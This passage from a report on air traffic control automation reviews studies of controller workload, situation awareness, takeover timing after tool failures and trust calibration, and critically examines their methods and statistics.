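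A controller's slow response can be a sign of high workload. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which controllers pressed a button to show they were ready before a question appeared, and the time they took was recorded. These delays could help fill the gaps when controllers are too busy to give ratings.

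NASA-TLX is better for comparing whole runs than for finding peaks in workload. If a tool makes 50 minutes of a run easier and 10 minutes much harder, controllers may still rate it better overall, even though the 10 harder minutes matter more for safety.

Communication time can be a misleading measure of workload when a tool changes how people communicate. If planning controllers send messages instead of telephoning, their telephone time falls even if their coordination work does not. The pattern of calls may be more useful than their length. Pang and colleagues counted how often a controller spoke twice in a row without a pilot's reply, or a pilot spoke twice without a controller's. These breaks in turn-taking were more common in the busier runs.

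Eye tracking is better at showing a shift in attention than a rise in effort. In the FAA's 2002 simulation, it showed that data controllers had turned from the radar to the tool, a change that workload ratings could not have detected. Brain and heart sensors record continuously without requiring controllers to answer questions, but Pang and colleagues think that privacy concerns and regulation make everyday use of these sensors very unlikely in the near future.

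A sensible minimum for a trial is a workload rating from both controllers every few minutes, a NASA-TLX score after each run, and the task log. If the ratings fall but the log shows controllers accepting advice faster and scanning less, the tool may have lowered their workload by making them less careful.

### Switching assistance on with brain signals

Some researchers want to use workload measurements during the work, so that the software helps only when the controller needs it. CODA's most active mode depends on such a measurement. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016) tested this idea in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index* with 12 students finishing a three-year controller course in Toulouse.

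Each student wore a cap with nine electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity. As a task gets harder, slow theta waves at the front of the head tend to strengthen and alpha waves further back tend to weaken. To calibrate the software to each student's signals, the students first did three minutes of easy work and three minutes of hard work. The software then calculated a workload index, averaged over 30 seconds, and switched the assistance on whenever the index rose above that student's threshold. It correctly distinguished easy from hard work 75% of the time in the calibration data.

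The assistance only changed the display. It hid alerts that were not critical and aircraft that would not enter the sector, highlighted the aircraft whose pilot was calling, and made the short-term conflict alert more noticeable. It did not find conflicts or recommend solutions.

Every student did two 15-minute runs, one with the assistance available and one without. Each run had five easy minutes, five in which traffic built up, and five hard minutes.

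| Comparison | Result | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Times the assistance switched on | More in the hard minutes than in the easy ones | 0.04 |
| Brain index in the hard minutes | Lower with assistance | 0.04 |
| Brain index in the easy minutes | No clear difference | 0.95 |
| Time taken to use the controls | Shorter with assistance | 0.045 |
| NASA-TLX score | Lower with assistance, but not reliably | 0.068 |

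The *p* value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the assistance had no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below 0.05. The students' own ratings therefore did not confirm a benefit, although Aricò and colleagues discuss them as if they did. The students rated the whole run, including the easy minutes, so their ratings may have hidden an improvement in the hard ones.

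The same index triggered the assistance and measured its benefit, so the students' faster use of the controls is better evidence of that benefit than the index is. But that result covers actions such as opening menus and entering levels, not how well the students kept aircraft apart.

The experiment also had no run with the assistance always on, so it can't show that brain signals are a better trigger than a button, a traffic count or no trigger at all. Highlighting the calling aircraft, for instance, might be just as useful in quiet periods. Aricò and colleagues argue that permanent assistance could leave controllers with too little to do, but did not test this.

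The case for using brain signals in an operational centre is weak so far. Controllers would have to wear the cap for a whole shift, and the display would change just when they were busiest. Aricò and colleagues also describe a similar trial with four experts, which found no statistically significant improvement.

### Predicting workload from traffic

A centre could do without sensors if it could estimate a controller's workload from the traffic. The obvious starting point is the number of aircraft. Pang and colleagues cite an earlier FAA simulation of en-route control in which each additional aircraft raised the controller's workload rating by about 0.3 points. This relationship varies, however, because controllers change their methods when they get busy. For example, a controller may keep workload steady as traffic grows by no longer offering direct routes.

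Pang and colleagues tried to improve on the aircraft count with a neural network that uses the position of every aircraft and the distances between them. Six retired approach controllers each handled simulated arrivals at Phoenix in three 25-minute runs. The first run had up to 6 aircraft and the second up to 21. The third was as busy as the second but added turbulence, a radio failure, a change of runway and an aircraft low on fuel. The controllers rated their workload from 1 to 7 three times per run.

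The table gives the share of cases in which each method chose the right one of the seven levels.

| Method | Light traffic | Heavy traffic | Heavy traffic with problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of aircraft | 31% | 31% | 32% |
| Number of aircraft and how close they are | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Neural network using three minutes of traffic | 55% | 74% | 70% |

Using distances improves the workload estimates, and the network's estimates are better still, probably because it also uses changes in the traffic. But these results rest on little data. Six controllers giving three ratings in each of three runs produce at most 54 ratings, and the team interpolated the rest. They also had to correct the original ratings because they were poor.

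The network can also give a range of levels instead of a single one. When the team asked for ranges that would include the true level 95% of the time, a typical range covered about five of the seven levels. A supervisor told that workload is between 2 and 6 still does not know whether to split the sector. In the heavy runs, the ranges also missed the true level more often than intended. The method assumes that the data used to set the ranges resemble the data used to test them. The team's statistical test rejected this assumption for all three kinds of run, although the team interpreted the result as support for it.

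The network also estimates workload at the end of the three minutes of data it processes, rather than half an hour ahead. To warn a supervisor in time to call in a second pair of controllers, it would need predicted traffic, which would contain all the trajectory errors described earlier. For now, a centre would do better to use such a model to flag periods for a supervisor to review than to let it switch automation on or off.

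### Lower workload and higher capacity

A tool can reduce a controller's average workload without allowing the sector to take more flights. In the illustrative hour, suppose that neither controller may exceed 70%. Suppose also that conflicts and alerts grow with the square of the number of flights, because each new flight could conflict with every other flight, and that all other work grows in proportion to the number of flights.

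Without the tool, the executive controller reaches the limit at 41 flights an hour. With the tool, and with the planning controller checking the alerts, the executive controller could handle 46. But the planning controller reaches the limit at 42, so the sector's capacity grows by only one flight an hour, even though the executive controller's occupancy falls by eight percentage points at the original level of traffic.

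Capacity also depends on how much workload a centre will accept. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, quotes a definition of capacity as the largest number of aircraft that controllers can handle at an acceptable workload. Without the tool, raising the limit in the example from 70% to 75% would increase capacity from 41 flights to 43, more than the tool achieves. Readers of a claim about higher capacity should therefore check whether the limit also changed.

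The trials described earlier give mixed evidence on workload. Controllers gave fewer instructions with URET. But controllers in the FAA's 2002 simulation said they worked harder with full automation, and the Maastricht controllers' workload ratings did not fall as they delegated more flights.

Researchers have mostly tested newer prototypes to see whether controllers accept the help. CODA's workshops in 2026 produced rules for handing over tasks rather than measurements of workload. Another European project, AISA, built software that monitors a centre's other tools and warns controllers when the tools' output does not match the traffic. According to CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness*, the software caught some errors that controllers missed. But controllers disliked its recorded voice messages because they expect only pilots to talk to them,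 and some thought the messages came too early. A tool like this could add to workload even if it prevents mistakes.

The organisations that develop the tools make the largest claims about capacity, including DLR's figure of up to 25% more traffic. These claims do not show that workload fell, since controllers can also handle more traffic by working harder.

A tool for traffic managers can raise capacity without making any flight easier to control. In *Investigating the capacity benefit of airborne speed adjustment*, Irvine (2015) studied small speed changes that bring flights into a sector closer to their planned times. These changes raise capacity by making the number of aircraft in the sector vary less. A centre that plans for 15 aircraft at once but sometimes gets 20 has to leave room for the extra 5. It could plan for more than 15 if it never got more than 17.

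Adding controllers remains the more certain way to increase capacity. In January 2025, the Jacksonville centre in Florida split a busy sector over the Gulf into two at flight level 370. The FAA lists a peak capacity of 21 aircraft in 15 minutes for the old sector, and 20 and 21 for the new ones. A flight that climbs from one new sector to the other counts in both, so the combined gain is smaller than the sum suggests, but it is still far more than 25%. However, each new sector needs its own controllers.

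A cautious centre would leave a sector's capacity unchanged when it installs a tool and raise it only after workload in the busiest periods has stayed within the limit for both controllers. Payne similarly advised starting with a conservative figure and increasing it with experience when airlines are allowed to choose their own routes, another change that affects controllers' work in ways that are hard to predict.

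### When there is too little to do

Performance can also suffer when workload is very low. A controller with few tasks has little reason to keep looking at each aircraft, and attention drifts. Small tasks, such as answering a pilot's first call, remind the controller that the aircraft is there. If automation takes over those tasks, the controller has to keep track of the traffic just by watching it, which is tedious and hard to do well for long.

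If a machine controls thirty of the forty flights in the example, the executive controller is left with ten flights and two conflicts. These take 9 minutes 30 seconds of work per hour, an occupancy of 16%, which is very light on the CAPAN scale. If the machine then fails, the controller immediately has the full 40 minutes of work per hour again, plus the time needed to find out what the machine was doing with each of the thirty flights.

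Most workload measures make underload look like a success. CAPAN sets an upper limit on workload but no lower one, and a low NASA-TLX score seems good. ISA is more useful here because its lowest rating means "underutilised", so a long run of 1s should concern a centre as much as a few 5s. The experiment in Toulouse could not test for boredom because its easy periods lasted only five minutes. Testing for boredom requires quiet sessions about as long as a controller's normal spell at the screen.

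Centres already combine sectors when traffic is light, which saves staff and gives the remaining controllers enough to do. When a machine handles some of the flights, a supervisor can't rely on the traffic count to decide when to combine sectors. The decision should depend on how many flights the controller is still handling and how many more the controller would have to take back if the machine stopped.

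## Keeping controllers aware of the traffic and able to take over

A controller who takes back thirty flights from a failed machine has to know where each one is and what it was about to do before giving the first clearance. Controllers learn this by finding and solving conflicts themselves, and they seem to learn less when they watch a machine do it.

### How controllers lose track of the traffic

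Suppose the executive controller notices that LMN21 and PQR48, from the earlier example, will cross at flight level 350. Before clearing LMN21 down to 330, the controller compares the two labels, estimates where the flights will meet and checks which other flights need 330. If the machine does all this, the controller may see only a new level on LMN21's label. If the machine then fails, the controller has to work out why LMN21 is at 330 and whether it can safely climb again.

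*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) cites laboratory experiments showing that people tend to remember what they did themselves better than what somebody did for them. But it also cites a series of air traffic studies from the 1990s in which taking paper flight strips away from controllers reduced their work without harming their grasp of the traffic. Some manual work may therefore add little to awareness, such as writing a level on a strip, which takes less thought than choosing the level.

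Long periods of watching also reduce vigilance, the ability to stay alert to rare events. Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, cite a study in which people's detection of targets fell by 15% during half an hour of monotonous work. They explain that a controller who supervises automation may then fail to notice that something is wrong, or may notice it without understanding it. An alarm helps much more with the first problem than with the second.

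### Measuring situation awareness

In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), researchers freeze the simulation and ask the controller questions about the traffic, such as the level of flight LMN21. The controller answers from memory, and the score is the share of correct answers.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), an experimenter telephones the controller while the traffic keeps moving and the display stays visible, and asks, for example, which of two aircraft is higher. The time taken to pick up the telephone shows how busy the controller is. The time from the question to the answer shows how quickly the controller can find or work out the information.

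The two methods can give different results for the same controller. A controller who has forgotten LMN21's exact level but knows that it is below PQR48 would fail a SAGAT question about the level but immediately answer a SPAM question about which flight is higher. A controller who has lost track of both flights can still answer the SPAM question correctly by searching the screen, but will take longer. SPAM is closer to most takeovers, because the radar display usually keeps working when a decision tool fails. SAGAT is more useful for measuring what a controller would still know while looking elsewhere, although freezing the traffic interrupts the work being studied.

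Questionnaires are cheaper than either, but controllers may not know what they have missed. Willems and Truitt's experiment shows the risk. They studied what would happen under Free Flight, an American proposal to let pilots choose their own routes while controllers mostly monitored. Sixteen fully certified controllers from 12 en-route centres each worked four half-hour runs in an invented sector. They controlled the traffic in two runs and, in the other two, watched recorded traffic that an expert had already kept apart. One run of each kind was busy, with a new aircraft every minute, and the other had about half as much traffic. After every run, the controllers had to put the aircraft's labels back in the right places on the display.

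| Measure | Monitoring compared with controlling |
|---|---|
| Time to answer SPAM questions about the present | Twice as long in busy traffic; no clear difference in light traffic |
| Time to answer SPAM questions about the future | No clear difference |
| Labels put back correctly | Fewer |
| Controllers' own ratings of their awareness | No clear difference |
| Workload ratings | Lower |
| Number and length of glances | No clear difference |

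While monitoring, the controllers looked as often as before and in a more regular order, but they took in less. Counting glances would not have revealed this loss, and a centre that used only questionnaires would have concluded that monitoring reduced workload with no drawbacks. Over a whole shift, controllers might also look less often, but half an hour was too short to show that.

The result for busy traffic is less certain than it appears. Each controller answered three questions about the present in each run, and the published statistics are consistent with an analysis that treated the 48 answers as if they came from 48 people. The experiment also didn't require anyone to take over. It shows that the monitoring controllers needed longer to find out what was happening, which they would have to do first if the machine stopped.

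### Licensed controllers with a faulty tool

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully certified controllers an aid for dealing with conflicts between aircraft in simulated Free Flight. In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and it improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and controllers detected one particular conflict better without it. A trial that tested the aid only when it was working would have missed this problem.

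This is a reason to test failures, though not necessarily to reject the aid. With invented figures, suppose controllers detect 90% of conflicts by themselves, 98% of those the aid also detects, and 60% of those it misses. The aid leaves them better off overall if it detects more than a share *r* of conflicts, where

*r* = (90 − 60) ÷ (98 − 60) = 79%

If the aid detects 95% of conflicts, controllers using it detect about 96%, compared with 90% unaided. But these percentages count all conflicts equally, and the conflicts the aid misses may be those that develop late, such as when an aircraft stops climbing, and leave the least time to recover.

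*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* (Borghini, Latrach and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent simulation, in which controllers went from helpful to faulty automation within a single run. Twenty professional controllers took part at France's civil aviation school in Toulouse, and the analysis used data from 17. The en-route sector held more than 15 aircraft on average, with up to three conflicts at once.

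For the first eight minutes, software solved conflicts with small speed changes, listed upcoming conflicts and sent many of the clearances by data link. The controllers then worked without these tools for eight minutes, after which the tools came back with faults. The conflict solver marked aircraft as dealt with when it had done nothing, and the conflict detection display showed conflicts that made no sense. The false marks are particularly dangerous because they draw the controller's attention away from those aircraft.

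The controllers might have been expected to do worst in the last phase. In fact, neither their own ratings nor an expert's differed reliably between phases, and nor did an index calculated from their brain signals. This could mean that they coped well, but the measure of performance is too weak to show it. Every minute, a window asked the controllers whether they were satisfied with how they were managing the traffic, and the team calculated:

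performance = (expert's rating ÷ controller's own rating) ÷ time taken to answer

A controller who rates himself 2 scores twice as high as one who rates himself 4, even if the expert gives both a 4 and they answer equally fast. The formula doesn't include how long the controllers took to discover a false mark or whether any aircraft lost separation. Everyone also went through the phases in the same order, so practice with the traffic could have hidden some of the harm from the faults.

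The brain index did differ when the team picked out each controller's best and worst moments, averaging 0.11 at the best and 0.07 at the worst. Borghini and colleagues acknowledge that choosing extremes can exaggerate a difference, and they call their findings exploratory. Only 16% of the worst moments came during the faulty phase, against 42% while the tools were working properly. The fault design is worth copying in tests of whether controllers can recover from a failure, but those tests would also need to record when each controller notices the fault and acts.

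### Students who had to take over

The clearest measurement of a delay in taking over comes from *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), which trained 204 undergraduates on a simplified radar display that usually held about eight aircraft. Half used a lower degree of automation, which highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left the student to decide whether they would conflict. The other half used a higher degree, which solved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet.

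In three half-hour runs, each student faced 30 conflicts. The automation handled 24 correctly and missed the same six in both groups. The students had to find those six and act on them.

When students resolved a missed conflict, those with more automation took 12.1 seconds longer than those with less. An aircraft flying at 450 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time. The share of missed conflicts resolved did not differ reliably between the groups. The students with less automation also tried to resolve more aircraft pairs that would have passed safely. Their workload was slightly higher, but not reliably so.

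Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so poorer awareness is only one possible explanation for the delay. The students with more automation also trusted it more and may have waited for it to act. Licensed controllers would probably find the missed conflicts faster than students, but they also have to handle radio calls, neighbouring sectors and more aircraft. Researchers should therefore measure the delay in professionals before anyone builds the 12-second figure into a procedure.

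### Is there enough time to intervene?

A controller can take over safely only if:

time available > time to notice + understand + decide + transmit + manoeuvre

A controller who takes over must act between the first sign of trouble and the moment the aircraft would lose separation. Suppose the machine fails and an alert sounds 120 seconds before LMN21 and PQR48 would lose separation. The controller takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 30 to understand the situation, 15 to choose a free level, and 15 to give one aircraft the clearance and hear the pilot repeat it. That aircraft then needs 40 seconds to descend 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet per minute. The total is 110 seconds, which leaves a margin of 10.

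These times are assumptions, and the margin disappears if any of them is slightly too short. Each row below changes one thing in the example.

| Change | Total time | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110 s | 10 s |
| The controller is as much slower as the students with more automation | 122 s | −2 s |
| No alert sounds, and the controller finds the problem after 30 seconds | 130 s | −10 s |
| Understanding takes twice as long | 140 s | −20 s |
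| The aircraft turns 30 degrees instead of descending | 150 s | −30 s |

The second row uses the delay that Griffiths and colleagues measured. The third assumes that the controller looks at each aircraft once a minute, so the average wait is 30 seconds and the longest is 60. The fourth uses a result from Willems and Truitt, whose monitoring controllers took twice as long to answer a question about busy traffic. The doubling is only a guide, because understanding a whole conflict is a bigger task than answering one question. In the last row, an aircraft flying at 450 knots has to move 5 nautical miles sideways, which takes 80 seconds even if it turns instantly.

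Transmitting and manoeuvring alone take 55 seconds in this example. The Zurich controller told the Tupolev to descend only 43 seconds before the collision over Überlingen.

Controllers need enough time for slow takeovers as well as average ones, because the slow ones cause the accidents. Suppose takeovers average 110 seconds and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. If controllers have 120 seconds, about 16% of takeovers will be too slow. They would need about 141 seconds to reduce that to one in a thousand. Real delays probably include more very slow cases than a normal distribution does, so a centre should look at its slowest recorded takeovers as well as the average.

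A machine that stops completely may leave several conflicts at once. The controller can work on the second while the first aircraft is manoeuvring, but still has to understand it, decide and transmit, which takes another 60 seconds. For *n* conflicts, the last one is resolved after:

110 + 60 × (*n* − 1) seconds

With three conflicts, as in the busiest moments of the Toulouse simulation, this comes to 230 seconds, or nearly four minutes. A second controller who also knows the traffic could shorten this time by working out solutions while the first speaks to pilots.

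The centre can give controllers more time by having the machine leave aircraft in a safe state whenever it stops. Mallard has a similar planning rule, which requires every plan to keep aircraft apart for 15 minutes if the radio fails. A controller who takes over such traffic has up to 15 minutes to understand it, instead of two. This may improve safety more than helping the controller react a few seconds faster. However, it makes routes less direct, adds level restrictions, and depends on the machine predicting the traffic correctly.

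### Keeping some of the work manual

One way to keep controllers involved is to leave some flights under their control. In Willems and Truitt's study, controllers put more labels back correctly after controlling traffic than after watching it. This supports the idea, but only for awareness of flights that the controllers handled themselves. When the Maastricht controllers shared a sector with a machine, they paid less attention to the machine's flights, which are the ones they would have to take back.

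Handling some flights manually may therefore keep controllers alert without making them much more aware of the rest of the traffic. The benefit should be greater if the manual flights cross the paths of the automated ones, because controllers then have to consider both, but this also creates more mixed conflicts. A centre could test this by asking SPAM questions about the automated flights only and comparing the answers with those from a run in which the controller handles every flight.

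Another option is to let the machine search for conflicts and require the controller to choose how to resolve them. The students' results support this, since those who had to judge each highlighted pair were faster when the automation missed a conflict. Clicking "accept" on a finished solution would not be enough, but choosing between two flight levels, or naming the other aircraft in the conflict, requires the controller to at least look at the traffic.

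Requiring controllers to make a choice takes time on every conflict, including those the machine would have solved correctly. In the busiest quarter of an hour, it could leave them too little attention to notice a failure. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, a one-point rise in a student's workload on a ten-point scale, relative to the student's own average, cut the odds of resolving a missed conflict by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue also reduced the odds. Required choices therefore suit quiet and moderate traffic better than peaks, unless the centre also limits the number of flights.

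### Lowering automation when vigilance falls

Automation could also hand work back to controllers only when their attention drifts. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues tested this with 14 professional controllers from Italy (*Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, 2019). Each 45-minute simulation run had about 100 aircraft in approach traffic based on Munich airport. Software did almost everything, and the controllers were to step in only if aircraft were in danger of losing separation.

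Each controller wore electrodes that recorded brain activity. In one run, the automation stayed at its highest level. In the other, the software checked a vigilance index every five minutes and lowered the automation if the index had been mostly low. The controller then had to accept arriving aircraft and deal with conflicts by hand. The software also highlighted aircraft that the controller had not looked at for some time, presented questions about the traffic and enlarged the sector. When vigilance recovered, the automation returned to its highest level.

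| Measure | Automation always high | Automation adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the vigilance index from the first five minutes to the last | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| Share of the run classed as low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Average time before first looking at a new aircraft | 4 to 5 seconds | About 4 seconds |
| Glances per second | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| NASA-TLX workload score | 38 | 43 |

The differences in low-vigilance time, first looks and glances were statistically significant, but the difference in workload was not. The team had too few controllers to test the two falls in the first row against each other. The controllers made more glances per second when the automation stayed high, although their vigilance was lower. As in the American experiment, the number of glances is a poor measure of what a controller takes in.

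The vigilance index is harder to trust than the table suggests. To calibrate it, the team recorded each controller during 15 minutes of monitoring and had the software treat the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low. During those first five minutes, the controllers also answered two questions about the traffic. The index may therefore partly reflect whether a controller has recently been given something to do. Lower automation included more questions and more manual tasks, which alone could raise the index.

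The faster first looks come from a separate measurement, but they also have a simple explanation, which is that a controller has to look at an aircraft to accept it by hand. Di Flumeri and colleagues did not measure how well the controllers performed, because the automation left the controllers almost nothing to do. The study therefore could not show that a more vigilant controller would have handled a failure better. Four of the team worked for BrainSigns, a company that develops such measurements, and had patented the classification method.

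The experiment also had no run in which the automation changed at random or on a timer, as the team point out. Two periods of manual work in every 45 minutes might have kept the controllers just as alert without measuring brain signals. Until someone tests this, the evidence for breaking up long periods of monitoring is stronger than the evidence for using brain signals to decide when to do so.

Sebastiani and colleagues reported that brain signals could separate high from low vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and only slightly less with two electrodes, which would make the equipment easier to wear. But their ten controllers appear to come from the same group of 14 in Italy, so this is not independent support. If 84% applied to each five-minute decision, about one decision in six would be wrong.

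Some of these errors could make matters worse. The students in Toulouse described earlier got more help when their brain signals indicated high workload, whereas the Italian controllers got less automation when their signals indicated low vigilance. Theta waves tend to strengthen in both states, so the software tells them apart using alpha waves, which tend to strengthen when vigilance falls but not under high workload. If it mistakes an overloaded controller for a bored one, it gives more work to someone who already has too much. A sensible safeguard would be to let the software hand back tasks only when traffic is light, whatever the sensors indicate.

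The software reviewed vigilance every five minutes, while the controller in the earlier example had two minutes in total. Adaptation this slow cannot help once a takeover has begun. It can only make the controller more likely to be paying attention when the failure occurs.

### Practising failures

Simulator practice lets controllers learn what a failure looks like and what to do first. These experiments offer little evidence of how much it helps, because none compared controllers who had practised with controllers who had not. In Griffiths and colleagues' experiment, the automation missed a conflict every 15 minutes on average, far more often than would be acceptable in service. Students with more automation were still slower overall than those with less, so knowing that the tool could fail, and often seeing it fail, was not enough to remove the delay.

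Practice should include failures without an alarm, such as the tool wrongly marking a conflict as solved. Some failures should come after a long quiet spell and others when several conflicts are developing at once. If the instructor always announces the failure or starts it in the first few minutes, the controller practises deciding and transmitting but not noticing that the tool has failed. Regular practice may also help limit the gradual loss of manual skill once a tool is in daily use.

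The same sessions can supply the times needed for the intervention calculation. An eye tracker can record when the controller first looks at the affected aircraft, and the radio recording shows when the clearance begins and when the pilot finishes repeating it. The time between the first look and the clearance includes both understanding the situation and deciding what to do, which an observer cannot reliably separate. The simulator can record how long the aircraft takes to return to a safe path.

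The centre should collect these takeover times from its own licensed controllers, including those at the end of a shift, and record them separately for one conflict and for several. If the slowest takeovers take longer than the machine's warning allows, the centre can assign fewer flights to the machine or require its clearances to stay safe for longer without further instructions. If neither is practical, the safety case cannot count the controller as a backup for that kind of failure.

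## Checking that trust matches what the tool can do

Even a controller with plenty of time will not step in unless they doubt the tool at the right moment. This requires calibrated trust, which is trust that matches how well the tool performs in the current situation.

The aim is therefore to match trust to the tool's reliability, not simply to increase it. If a tool is reliable for level aircraft but not for climbing ones, a training course that raised everyone's trust would help controllers who trust it too little in level flight, but would increase the danger from those who already trust it too much in climbs.

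Undertrust can reduce accuracy as well as waste time. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) cites experiments in which people using an automated aid were less accurate than the aid alone because they failed to recognise when it was right.

### Low trust and heavy reliance

A controller can distrust a tool and still follow it when there is no time to check it. In the earlier example, checking a recommendation took 20 seconds and solving the conflict without the tool took 30. Suppose an executive controller who rates the tool 2 out of 5 for trust gets twelve recommendations in a busy 15 minutes and has two minutes to spare for them. Checking them all would take four minutes and solving all the conflicts without the tool would take six, so the controller checks six recommendations and accepts the other six unread.

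Research on pilots suggests the same. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 US military aviators do four simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for each. The automation was right 70% of the time in some runs and 90% in others. The aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used it, but they were more likely to follow its prompts when their workload was higher. The sample was too small to rule out a modest link between trust and use.

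*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of earlier experiments, also suggests that the link between trust and use is weak. People who trusted automation more did not necessarily use it more. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A centre that saw trust improve after a software upgrade could therefore easily overestimate how much its controllers' behaviour had changed.

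Reliance also depends on how confident controllers are in their own ability. In Patton's laboratory experiments, people used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. A controller in their first month on a sector may therefore follow a tool that a colleague with twenty years' experience overrules, even if both give it the same trust score.

Zhong, Goh and Woo point out in *Heading Toward Trusted ATCO-AI Systems* that controllers in Metzger and Parasuraman's simulations did not give the conflict aid high trust ratings even when it was 100% reliable. Yet when the aid was inaccurate, controllers were worse at detecting one conflict with it than without it. Controllers may therefore rely too much on a tool even if they don't give it high trust ratings.

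### Measuring whether controllers accept the right advice

A better test is to mix correct and deliberately wrong advice in a simulation and record which advice each controller accepts. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, turns the results into two numbers:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

*H* is the share of correct advice that the controller accepts, and *F* is the share of wrong advice that they accept. The function *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1.

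Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the controller tells correct advice from wrong advice. It is zero if they accept both equally often. Bias, *c*, measures the controller's overall tendency to accept or reject advice. It is negative if they tend to accept and positive if they tend to reject.

The table compares two invented controllers. The last two rows assume 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

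| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (*H*) | 90% | 70% |
| Wrong advice accepted (*F*) | 40% | 15% |
| *z*(*H*) | 1.28 | 0.52 |
| *z*(*F*) | −0.25 | −1.04 |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 40 | 15 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 90 | 270 |

The two controllers are almost equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, but they err in opposite directions. Telling A to be more careful and B to be more willing to accept advice would change their bias but not their ability to tell good advice from bad, which *d′* measures. To raise *d′*, the centre has to give them more time, better information about the advice, or practice in recognising its faults.

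Which bias is better depends on how often the tool is wrong and how much each mistake matters. In signal detection theory, the bias that keeps the total cost lowest satisfies:

*e*^(*c* × *d′*) = (share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is correct) × (cost of accepting wrong advice ÷ cost of rejecting correct advice)

If 10% of the advice is wrong, A's bias is ideal when accepting wrong advice is about 4 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice, and B's is ideal when it is about 13 times as harmful. A's readiness to accept advice may be right for a direct route that only saves fuel, but even B may be too trusting when the advice is to descend through another aircraft's level.

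Time pressure can change both sensitivity and bias even if the controller's opinion of the tool stays the same. Suppose B has time to check only half of the recommendations and accepts the rest unread. B then accepts 85% of correct advice and 57.5% of wrong advice, so sensitivity falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and bias falls from 0.3 to −0.6. The most cautious controller in a quiet simulation may therefore be among the least careful when busy, so the test needs both quiet and busy runs.

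The test also needs many wrong recommendations. With only 20, A would accept about 8 and B about 3. Even if the two controllers were equally likely to accept wrong advice, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. But controllers learn to expect errors in a simulation that contains dozens of them. Spreading the errors over many sessions reduces this problem but takes longer.

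Another difficulty arises when a controller accepts every wrong recommendation, because *z* of 100% is infinite. Analysts usually avoid this by adding 0.5 to each count of accepted recommendations and 1 to each total.

Calibration can still be poor when a single pair of figures for all traffic looks good. The overall *d′* may look respectable even if a controller accepts 85% of the tool's advice on level aircraft and 85% on climbs, although the tool is much worse at climbs. The centre should therefore calculate the figures separately for the kinds of traffic that the tool handles better or worse.

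### How British controllers learn a tool's weak cases

Controllers already calibrate their trust in conflict detection without this mathematics. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) watched controllers at work in two UK operations rooms, observed trainees in simulators, and talked with 12 controllers for about an hour each on average. The study is part of Project Bluebird, the partnership that is also developing Mallard.

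One controller said that when they wanted to climb an aircraft, a tool showed many possible conflicts, at least half of which were never conflicts. Controllers had to get good at recognizing and ignoring these false alerts. Another controller thought a tool was right about 90% of the time but watched it more closely in certain situations, explaining, "I've been caught out here before."

Procter and Rouncefield call the boundaries between these situations "trust contours". Controllers learn them partly by swapping tips about what a tool does well and badly. They work in watches, groups that share the same shifts, and different watches end up using the same tool somewhat differently.

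A later paper, *Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026), describes what controllers do when they doubt a tool. They recall similar cases, use what they know about how the tool works, and compare its output with that of other tools. They are also trained never to rely on tools alone when making a decision.

Comparing tools works only if they have different sources of error. If the executive controller forgets to enter a clearance, the conflict display and the monitoring aid may both use the old clearance and agree. Suppose two tools each miss 5% of conflicts. If their errors are independent, both tools miss the same conflict in 0.25% of cases, but if all their errors come from the same bad data, they both miss the same 5%. The aircraft's actual climb on radar is a better check than another prediction from the same flight plan.

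Controllers adjust to colleagues in a similar way. With an experienced colleague whose style they know, they leave more of the agreement about a flight unspoken and take shortcuts that get aircraft through the sector faster. With someone unfamiliar or newly qualified, they state their intentions explicitly and work more formally. They still start with some trust, because the colleague has passed the same training and checks.

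Like a new colleague, a new tool has the centre's approval, but controllers have not yet worked with it. The tool is easier to learn than a colleague in one respect, because every workstation runs the same software, so a weakness that one controller finds exists for all of them. But if controllers share what they find only in conversation, one watch may know about a weakness months before another.

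Observation can reveal such habits, which a questionnaire designer might never think to ask about, but it cannot show how often the controllers' judgement is correct. Procter and Rouncefield did not count how many of the dismissed conflicts were real, and "90%" is one controller's impression. Their conclusion that controllers work safely with imperfect tools is plausible, given how rarely aircraft collide, but the low accident rate also reflects the pilots, the safety nets and the spare distance in the separation minimum.

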